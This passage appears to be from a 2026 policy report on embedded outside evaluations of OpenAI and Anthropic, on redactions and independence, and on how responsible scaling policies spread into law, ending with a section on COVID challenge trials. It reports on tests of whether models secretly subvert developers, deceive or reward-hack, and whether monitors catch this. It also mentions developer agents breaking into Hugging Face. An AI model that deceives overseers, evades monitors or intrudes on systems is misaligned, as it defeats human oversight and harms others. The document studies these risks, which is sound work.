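Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing. It is in early discussions with Hugging Face, which could bring an unusual perspective because it recently reconstructed an attack on its own systems by a rival developer's agents.

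### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It agreed to different terms with each organization, so some assessments are more independent than others.

Apollo has the most detailed published terms for access to staff and records. Its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, by testing four claims:

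- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- Anyone monitoring a model would be able to detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

To test these claims, Apollo can see code, training data, training records and intermediate versions of models. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) explains that this access covers only the models, periods and questions that OpenAI has agreed to. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has promised not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable.

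Apollo has less freedom to publish what it learns in discussions with OpenAI employees. Either OpenAI must formally confirm the information, in what the agreement calls an *attestation*, or Apollo must establish the same fact independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that somebody switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the monitor's records or if OpenAI confirmed it. Otherwise, Apollo could only report that OpenAI had declined to attest to something and explain how this limited its conclusions.

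Transluce has agreed to a shorter pilot with OpenAI, lasting six weeks from early December. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking. It can use some of its own tools and tests and can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
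|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six | A team that OpenAI must approve |
| Period | Began in October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| What they may see | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, with the exclusions above | Training material and models, within an agreed scope | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
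| Whom they may talk to | Staff, whom Anthropic encourages to share information | Staff authorized by OpenAI, with follow-up on confidential matters going through the company | Researchers approved by OpenAI, according to Mother Jones |
| What the company may redact | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
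| Whether they may say so | Yes, and they may dispute it | Yes, with an explanation of how it affects the conclusions | Yes, if it meaningfully affected the conclusions |

Transluce has access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. This restriction could matter more than the redactions. If Transluce found that the internal model deceived people much more often than the released ones, it would have to leave this out of its public report. The board committee that oversees safety at the OpenAI Foundation would still find out, because it will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

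METR plans two assessments at OpenAI. In the first, METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model tries tasks and learns from scores. METR can choose what to investigate there, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. In the second, METR will assess whether OpenAI's monitors can detect dangerous behaviour, but the two organizations had only a preliminary agreement about this assessment in November.

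Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the first assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted its researchers to get about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but the footnote is OpenAI's own statement.

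Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. It specializes in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Its researchers will monitor training runs and help find and correct unwanted behaviour. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. This work could make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire is not well placed to judge OpenAI, because it would partly be assessing its own work.

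### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

The main complaint about OpenAI's programme is that it falls short of what Altman offered. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion about the programme as a whole, but he welcomed it because OpenAI had chosen credible evaluators without being forced to. He noticed that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

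Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale. She objected that the assessors' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots," and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

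Her point about blind spots is the most important one, because an evaluator can only request a document if it knows or suspects that the document exists. An employee who mentions a problem in passing can direct the evaluator to records it would never have thought to request. Slack can help in a similar way, but it also contains a lot of private and commercial material, which may be why OpenAI left it out. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts the Apollo team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report a problem without their managers finding out would therefore have good reason not to contact Apollo.

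OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models, which were chosen for their importance to the safety claims under review.

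Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, but the details are still open, and it is too early to know whether OpenAI will grant that access. As with SecureBio, Transluce will therefore be writing its first report while it depends on the same company for the next one.

### What redaction did to METR's November report

METR's study of the pace of Anthropic's research is the best test so far of what happens when a developer can redact evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the study, whereas it can redact only narrow categories from METR's embedded programme. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the study's findings depended on the missing material. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the study began "well before" the embedded programme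 and is separate from it.

At the top of its report, METR told readers that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

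Zvi noted that the missing material included METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might stop AI from speeding up research much further. Readers would need that analysis to judge whether the speedup was likely to continue.

Much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure what to make of it. This uncertainty makes the redactions more harmful, because other experts could suggest explanations the team had missed, but only if they could see the evidence. If the evidence had been clear, readers would have lost little by accepting METR's summary.

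McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that giving other developers "a roadmap" would worsen the risks that worried METR. This argument is serious and applies to much of the evidence an embedded evaluator could find. But the redactions also protected Anthropic's commercial secrets shortly before it planned to sell shares to the public, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

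The redactions did not stop METR from criticizing Anthropic. The main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, may have been welcome to a company looking for investors, so the companion report is better evidence of METR's independence. In that report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published this disagreement even though Anthropic had the same redaction rights over the review.

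Redaction became more of a problem as evaluators saw more confidential material. After reviewing Anthropic's first sabotage report, METR (2025) found that the redactions were accurately marked and, on balance, justified by the reasons the company had given publicly. By November, METR had seen much more of what Anthropic wanted to keep secret, so its conclusion was better informed, but readers could see less of the evidence for it.

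METR's Ajeya Cotra has argued that open evidence has to come before auditing. Accounting shows why the order might matter. An accountant can check a company's books in private because there are public rules for keeping books and a long record of what goes wrong. Nobody has comparable rules for deciding whether an AI model is safe enough or whether AI is dangerously accelerating research. Experts need public evidence to develop such rules, and until they do, an auditor's approval is mostly the auditor's opinion.

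### Small teams and invited guests

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs used the same comparison to criticize the company: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Large banks have teams of examiners, rotating staff, and procedures developed over decades. A small team with an employee's access also has to read an employee's share of documents, so it will leave some things unreviewed.

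John Strand, who owns another security company, welcomed the same announcement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for. The two views are compatible, because six well-placed people can find problems that outsiders wouldn't, but they can't show that there are no others.

METR and Redwood had already run into this limit while investigating the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI at first admitted them for only two days, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material to analyze that they had to delegate much of the work to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. Greenblatt said the agents' output was often wrong, missing key details or very hard to understand.

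A bigger weakness in the comparison with banks is that a bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away, because the law gives the regulator the right to be there. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this made them doubt the evaluators' independence. OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce employees who will work there, and can screen them for security or confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. Any company would want to check people before showing them its most sensitive systems, but it could use the same checks to keep out a difficult critic.

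Both companies chose METR after it had said that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its own conclusion, so they have not simply picked friendly reviewers so far. The power to choose could matter more later, for example if a company replaced an evaluator after an embarrassing report, and evaluators know this could happen even if it never does. METR's staff have said that companies' willingness to give access limits their work more than METR's own capacity or expertise does.

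METR has also warned people against relying on it too much. Its staff have tried to dispel the idea that METR officially oversees all the developers and would tell the public if anything really worrying were happening. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR said that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. Employee-like access makes such deception harder, because a dishonest company has more to falsify and more people who might expose it. OpenAI's narrower terms offer less of this protection.

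### OpenAI's dismissals

Around October 1, 2026, while the terms of embedded evaluation were still being negotiated, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Two of them say the company told them the dismissals were over their contact with outside safety groups. OpenAI says they broke its rules on handling information and denies retaliating.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because contact with an outside group could also involve sharing information that OpenAI's rules protected. The dispute is then about what the researchers shared, whether they had permission, and whether OpenAI would have treated another employee the same way. Outsiders cannot settle these questions without seeing the communications and knowing OpenAI's reasons.

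One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, according to Boise State Public Radio. That job had involved the kind of exchange that embedded evaluators need. After the dismissals, the three said they worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise. When OpenAI announced its programme in November, Korbak called Altman's talk of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. He argued that embedded auditing will work only if auditors get the same access as employees, not if a company hires them to do one specific job.

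A former employee who lost his job in this way is not a neutral witness, but Transluce's description of its own access supports his narrower claim about the terms. Whoever is right about the cause of the dismissals, employees who saw colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over outside contacts may be reluctant to speak frankly to an evaluator. A clear written rule about what they can share, and with whom, would help more than a general assurance that OpenAI does not retaliate.

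### Payment, free access and jobs

Evaluators that accept payment from developers have a conflict of interest, because a developer can hire someone else. Accountants have the same conflict, since they are paid by the companies they audit, but the law limits what else they can sell to those companies. No such limits apply to AI evaluators, so each one has to make its own rules.

METR refuses payment from developers and relies on donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Transluce and its staff are also taking no payment for the OpenAI pilot, though OpenAI will pay for the computing power and provide devices and temporary workspace. These contributions seem hard to avoid, since a company is unlikely to let outsiders copy an unreleased model onto their own machines.

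Free use of AI models outside an assessment is a less obvious benefit. AI companies charge for their models by the token, and METR's *Featured Research* lists "evaluations, research, and engineering" as the uses of the free tokens METR receives. Only the first is necessary to test a company's model. Free tokens for research and engineering save METR money on work it would do anyway, so a company that withdrew its support could harm that work as well as an evaluation.

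Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR refuses payment, which helps it meet the financial requirement. Its operational independence depends on how much of its daily work relies on free tokens and how easily it could pay for them itself. An evaluator could show how dependent it is by publishing the value of the free access it receives from each company.

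Goodfire has had a different kind of financial tie. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But Goodfire's investors still have a reason to keep OpenAI happy that a nonprofit such as METR doesn't have, because OpenAI might one day buy Goodfire.

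People also move between developers and evaluators. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, was an alignment researcher at OpenAI until 2022. A developer's former employees know what records it keeps and which questions its staff would find hard to answer. They may also have friends there, and evaluators who hope to work at a developer may not want to offend it. The field is so small that an organization would struggle to hire people with the right expertise while avoiding such ties.

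Social ties are a reason to be careful, but they do not show that METR has softened any finding. METR gave stronger evidence of pressure in the Frontier Risk Report, where it admitted that its need for good relations had affected what it published. That pressure came from its need for access, which it would have even if none of its staff had ever worked at a developer.

The companies also worry that an evaluator who changes jobs could take secrets to a rival. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has a section on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which usually means a wait before someone takes a job that could create a conflict. Such waits can also protect the public by making it harder for an evaluator to go straight from judging a company to working for it. However, they would leave the evaluators' staff with fewer places to work next.

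### What the evaluators promise to disclose

Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported doubts about both the field's independence and the state of its science. The evaluators' main answer to the first doubt is to publish the conditions under which they work:

- METR says whether a developer redacted anything important to its conclusions, and has promised to describe the scope and limits of its access to Anthropic.
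- Transluce will report what extra access it asked for, which requests OpenAI granted or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will document its conditions using the AEF-1 standard.
- Apollo will publish two reports with its methods and limitations, including the questions that it could not assess.

Goodfire has said much less. Mother Jones found Goodfire's announcement the vaguest of the four, promising "deep access" with little explanation of what that means.

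Transluce's promise to list refused requests is especially useful because readers would otherwise not know about the refusals. If OpenAI turned down a request for the records of one training run, readers would at least know where the assessment had a gap. They could also compare OpenAI's refusals over time.

Even with disclosure, someone else must act on what the evaluator reports. At OpenAI, Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings, so someone other than OpenAI's managers can check whether a redaction hid a problem. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it belongs to the foundation's board, so its members are not outsiders as a bank regulator is. Transluce says that embedded assessments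 cannot replace other forms of public transparency and oversight, and it plans to keep doing fully public research and investigating incidents from outside.

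## How did written safety policies spread from a nonprofit's proposal to companies and law?

The law mostly leaves AI developers to decide how much risk is acceptable, so evaluators who work inside a company often judge it by the promises in its own frontier safety policy. METR helped invent these policies in 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals. Anthropic adopted the first one and said in print that it got the idea from METR. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies, and California and the European Union had begun to ask for something similar. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a central part of METR's idea, the promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind.

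### How a policy works

A frontier safety policy is a set of if-then promises. For each dangerous capability, the developer sets a threshold and commits to the safeguards it will use if tests show that a model has crossed that threshold.

The proposal that became METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) uses biological weapons as an example. If a model could coach a would-be terrorist through laboratory procedures, the developer would need to stop all users, including its own staff, from getting that help, and prevent theft of the weights. If it couldn't control the users, it could not deploy the model, even internally. If it couldn't protect the weights, it would have to secure them as well as possible and build no more models with that ability until its security was good enough.

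METR hoped this approach would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. If the tests are accurate, development stops when a dangerous capability appears and continues otherwise. The two groups can agree on this rule even if they disagree about how soon it will stop development. But METR warned that the science of these tests was very new, and that they might miss real dangers or constantly raise false alarms.

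Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets a threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic's safeguards for such models include classifiers, programs that check prompts and answers and block dangerous ones. Only trusted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find jailbreaks and maintains security controls to protect the models' weights.

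It has been hard to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests doesn't show that a novice could use the model to make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had switched on the safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025 as a precaution.

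### Who had the idea?

Anthropic adopted its policy on September 19, 2023, a week before METR published its proposal. Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues call Anthropic's policy "the original example" in *Responsible Scaling*.

In its policy, Anthropic (2023) wrote that its commitments were in the spirit of a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals (now METR) were developing. In the announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with leadership in "originating and spearheading" the framework, "which inspired our approach." METR credited Christiano with much of the framework's intellectual content and design, and thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with the framing and language.

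The developer confirms this change in its own policy, and it is a larger change than OpenAI's adoption of nine recommendations on its gpt-oss tests.

METR proposed the general design, with five components: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Anthropic turned this into rules a company could follow. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. An AI that could only play chess would be level 1. Anthropic put its own models of the time at level 2, because they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. Level 3 was for models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed low-level autonomous abilities.

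Anthropic also promised to test a model whenever its effective compute had grown fourfold, and every three months to catch other improvements. It intended the tests to give a warning while a model still needed about six times more effective compute to reach the danger level. A model that narrowly avoided the warning at one test should therefore still be below the danger level at the next, after a fourfold increase in effective compute. A year later, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to provide this margin, and that it could not confidently predict the margin with its techniques.

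METR and Christiano advised on the first policy's tests for autonomy, and researchers writing a RAND report on protecting model weights advised on security, but Anthropic credited only ARC Evals with originating the framework.

### Would companies have written such policies anyway?

Governments were already pressing AI companies to say how they would manage severe risks. Anthropic and other developers had made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and Anthropic noted that its level 2 deployment measures overlapped substantially with those commitments. In October the British government published a list of best practices for "responsible capability scaling", its term for making safeguards stricter as models become more dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* welcomed the government's support for the idea.

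However, METR may have prompted some of this government interest. METR wrote that it had been consulting several parties about the idea, and in a footnote to that statement it cited a press release from a California state senator and a speech by Michelle Donelan, then the British science secretary. The footnote doesn't show who influenced whom, but it makes it risky to assume that the British request would have happened without METR.

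Without METR, Anthropic would probably still have published some safety commitments in 2023 or soon after, since it had already made some to the White House. It is much less clear whether they would have included a promise to stop training under stated conditions. That promise could cost a company a great deal, and METR had made it one of the five components.

### From one company to twelve

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic says its policy encouraged both companies to adopt similar standards "within a few months", although Google DeepMind published its framework eight months after Anthropic's policy.

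In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) describes one way such encouragement might work. He writes that when new recruits joined because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. This is plausible in a field where companies compete for the same researchers. But Amodei is describing his own company's influence, and OpenAI or Google DeepMind would need to confirm it. For these two policies, the evidence supports no more than "sequence only".

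Governments did more to bring in the next group of companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies. METR's list of published policies, dated February 8, 2025, also includes Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The companies more likely published so close together because of the public deadline than because of a sudden interest in METR's proposal.

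Four more companies later joined the original 16. Of the 20, 12 had published a policy by December 2025, including Magic, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had publicly promised a safety framework but had not published one ten months after the deadline: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

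The table compares METR's five components from 2023 with its count of what the twelve policies contained in December 2025.

| Component in METR's proposal | What METR asked for | How many of the twelve policies had it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Signs that it would be unsafe to continue | 9 had capability thresholds |
| Protections | The safeguards needed to contain the risk | 12 had safeguards for deployment; 11 had security for the weights |
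| Evaluation | Tests that catch early warnings | 9 covered when to test; 7 aimed to bring out a model's full abilities |
| Response | Willingness to pause | 9 had conditions for halting deployment; 8 for halting development |
| Accountability | Oversight, and an orderly way to change the policy | 12 had both |

Every policy included some form of oversight and a way to update the document, which are fairly easy to promise. Fewer included conditions for halting development, which could make a company fall behind its competitors. Amazon and xAI had conditions for halting deployment but not development.

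These counts show whether a policy included an element, not how strong that element was. METR warns that the policies differ substantially. Cohere's policy, for example, covers insecure code and discriminatory outputs, while most of the others concentrate on catastrophes. The dangers that the policies address most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research.

METR has not graded the policies the way the COVID Tracking Project graded states' data, and it says listing a policy is not an endorsement. Grades might push companies to improve, but METR would be an awkward grader because it would be judging documents it had helped write. In late 2025, it reported that it was still helping AI companies develop their policies.

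### From company policies to law

The European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. For each major risk, signatories must define measurable levels of risk based at least partly on what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not yet reached.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, goes further because it is compulsory for large developers. They must write, publish and comply with a framework that explains how they use thresholds to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act also requires frontier developers to publish frameworks.

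Several outsiders see company policies as the source of these rules. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the policies as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Anthropic says more cautiously that the principles behind the policies "helped to inform" early AI policy. Neither GovAI nor Anthropic wrote the laws. The policies and the rules are worded similarly enough that coincidence is unlikely, but without a statement from legislators or the code's drafters, METR's influence on the rules remains "sequence only".

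METR had hoped for this outcome. It expected companies to work out practical problems under voluntary policies, which would improve later regulation. It also expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough on their own. Readers worried that METR was presenting its idea as a good substitute for regulation, so in October 2023 it edited the proposal to make clear that it was not.

A Californian developer that breaks its published framework is now also breaking the law. But developers still choose their own thresholds and which promises to put in the legally required document. Anthropic, for example, addresses legal requirements in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

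Nathan Calvin of Encode has criticized this arrangement. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Calvin objects to Anthropic being the first company to create a weaker compliance framework alongside its main policy, and to the weaker framework containing nothing binding on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, California can enforce the weaker framework, which does not cover internal deployment, when outsiders know least about a model.

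### Did the policies change what Anthropic did?

The best evidence that a policy changed a company's conduct is Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic says it developed more accurate classifiers to meet its level 3 standard, and that some other companies have since introduced similar ones. Anthropic might have built the classifiers anyway, but the policy made them a condition for releasing more capable models.

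Anthropic also changed its policy when it was hard to follow. In 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse. In May 2025, the month it first activated the level 3 safeguards and had to meet their security standard, Anthropic lowered that standard so that it no longer covered attacks by sophisticated insiders. It disclosed both changes and described the second as minor.

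The largest change came on February 24, 2026, when Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the promise to pause if safeguards fell behind. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Firstpost reports that Anthropic, explaining the change to Business Insider, cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

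Anthropic explained in its announcement that it had hoped a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the tests were too ambiguous to convince them. It added that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. RAND, for instance, had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

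The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic sets public goals, reports its progress on them, and publishes a risk report every three to six months. In some circumstances, an outside expert must review the report. Anthropic promises to follow its industry recommendations in certain cases where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

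Anthropic mainly argues that one company's pause might make the world less safe. If a careful developer stops and its competitors do not, the least careful developers set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. METR had anticipated this problem in 2023. Its proposal let a developer continue if competitors posed an unacceptable risk, but only after it had tried all other options, including lobbying intensively for regulation. The developer would also have to tell its employees, its board and governments that its scaling was no longer safe.

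Anthropic's first policy had an even narrower exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. Anthropic gave up the general commitment in 2026, when the situation it feared had, by its own account, "not yet arisen". It kept part of the openness that METR wanted, since its risk reports must discuss any gaps between its safeguards and its recommendations for the industry.

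Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI developer's safety promises worthless. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself.

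Anthropic's defenders are right that its first policy allowed changes with the board's approval. But in the same document, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, which gave readers good reason to believe it meant to keep the commitment. If a company can withdraw a promise when competition makes it expensive, the promise offers little protection in the situation METR designed it for.

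### OpenAI's restrictions on Astra

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, appears to have had more effect on GPT-6 Astra. The framework has two main thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model at the Critical level, which could create a new kind of severe threat, also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

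On September 1, 2026, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Axios reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities. OpenAI had paused some internal uses of Astra in August, which fits the requirement for safeguards during development.

This is close to what METR proposed in 2023. OpenAI had defined a dangerous capability in advance, decided that a model had it, and limited access to that capability without withholding the whole model. However, the policy may have shaped the restrictions more than it caused them. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only weeks before, which gave the company a strong reason to restrict Astra even without a policy. OpenAI also wrote the threshold itself and decided whether its safeguards were sufficient.

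### Anthropic reaches a threshold

The first big test of Anthropic's revised policy came in November 2026 and concerned its threshold for a doubling in the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, a company progressing twice as fast would make two years' progress in one, and its effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

On November 10, five days after METR published its finding that progress had roughly doubled, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was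 uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. Anthropic does not credit METR in either of the reasons quoted from the filing, and the timing alone does not show that METR's study prompted the decision.

For this threshold, Anthropic plans to do more security research, keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems, test its models' behaviour systematically, and have an outside expert review its risk reports. Its recommendations for the industry are much stricter. A developer should make a strong argument that even attackers backed by a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. It should also show that insiders, up to the chief executive, could not misuse the models. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting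 these recommendations alone.

That month, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and called it a proactive step to meet a higher standard. The old commitment wasn't needed for this, since Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought best. But when a delay is voluntary, Anthropic also decides when the safeguards are good enough to proceed.

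Amodei now wants a law that would give regulators part of that decision. Mathur reports that Amodei's proposal would require companies to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models, and regulators could block training or deployment if they judged the risk unacceptable.

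## Do AI advocacy groups work as 1Day Sooner did?

AI advocacy groups rarely work as 1Day Sooner did. 1Day Sooner represented people willing to take a risk and asked governments to let them. The AI groups mostly ask companies and governments to hold back, and most of their supporters have taken no more risk than signing a petition. Britain ran the kind of trial 1Day Sooner wanted, but probably not because of its campaign, and too late to speed up the first vaccines. The AI groups' best result came when OpenAI wanted to change its corporate structure and needed two state officials not to object.

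### What 1Day Sooner asked for

In an ordinary phase three trial, the last stage before a vaccine's approval, researchers give the vaccine or a placebo to tens of thousands of people and wait for enough of them to catch the disease. In March 2020, *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith) proposed deliberately infecting a much smaller group of volunteers instead. It warned that many thousands of people would die for every week of delay.

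1Day Sooner's founders read about the idea and put up a sign-up page within weeks. One of them, Josh Morrison, had already founded a group that promotes kidney donation, in which people also accept a medical risk to help someone else. 1Day Sooner's *Mission, Goals & Principles* (2020) reports that nearly 40,000 people signed up as potential volunteers.

1Day Sooner made specific requests. In July 2020 it organized an open letter urging Francis Collins, director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), to start preparing for challenge trials immediately. About 125 scientists and other public figures signed, including 15 Nobel laureates. In Britain it petitioned Parliament to fund a quarantine facility for 100 to 200 volunteers, according to IFLScience. Alastair Fraser-Urquhart, the 18-year-old student who organized the petition, was one of the first people British researchers infected,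 in March 2021 (Rosenheck 2022, *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*).

1Day Sooner also called on the British researchers to publish their protocol (the detailed plan for the study) before recruiting anyone, so it was looking after the volunteers' interests as well as campaigning for the trial.

### Was it ethical to infect volunteers?

The bioethicist Ruth Macklin raised several objections to challenge trials in The Hastings Center's *Human Challenge Studies for Covid-19 Vaccine*. Researchers had long held that such trials require an accepted treatment for the disease, and COVID-19 had none. Nobody knew how well the people signing up understood the risks. Macklin also expected payment to attract a disproportionate number of people who were poor or from ethnic minorities.

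Marsh, Magalhaes and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing altruistic motivation in potential volunteers for SARS-CoV-2 challenge trials*, surveyed 1,911 of 1Day Sooner's volunteers and 999 other adults. When asked for their top three reasons for volunteering, 96% of the volunteers included helping others and only 4% included payment. The volunteers were less likely than the other adults to have incomes below $25,000 (11% compared with 22%) and more likely to be white. These results count against Macklin's prediction, but not decisively, because some of the researchers worked for 1Day Sooner, only a quarter of the volunteers they contacted completed the survey, and a trial that paid well might have attracted different people.

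1Day Sooner could only partly claim to speak for people who would take the risk, because more than half of the volunteers in the survey were over 35 and the British trial took nobody older than 30.

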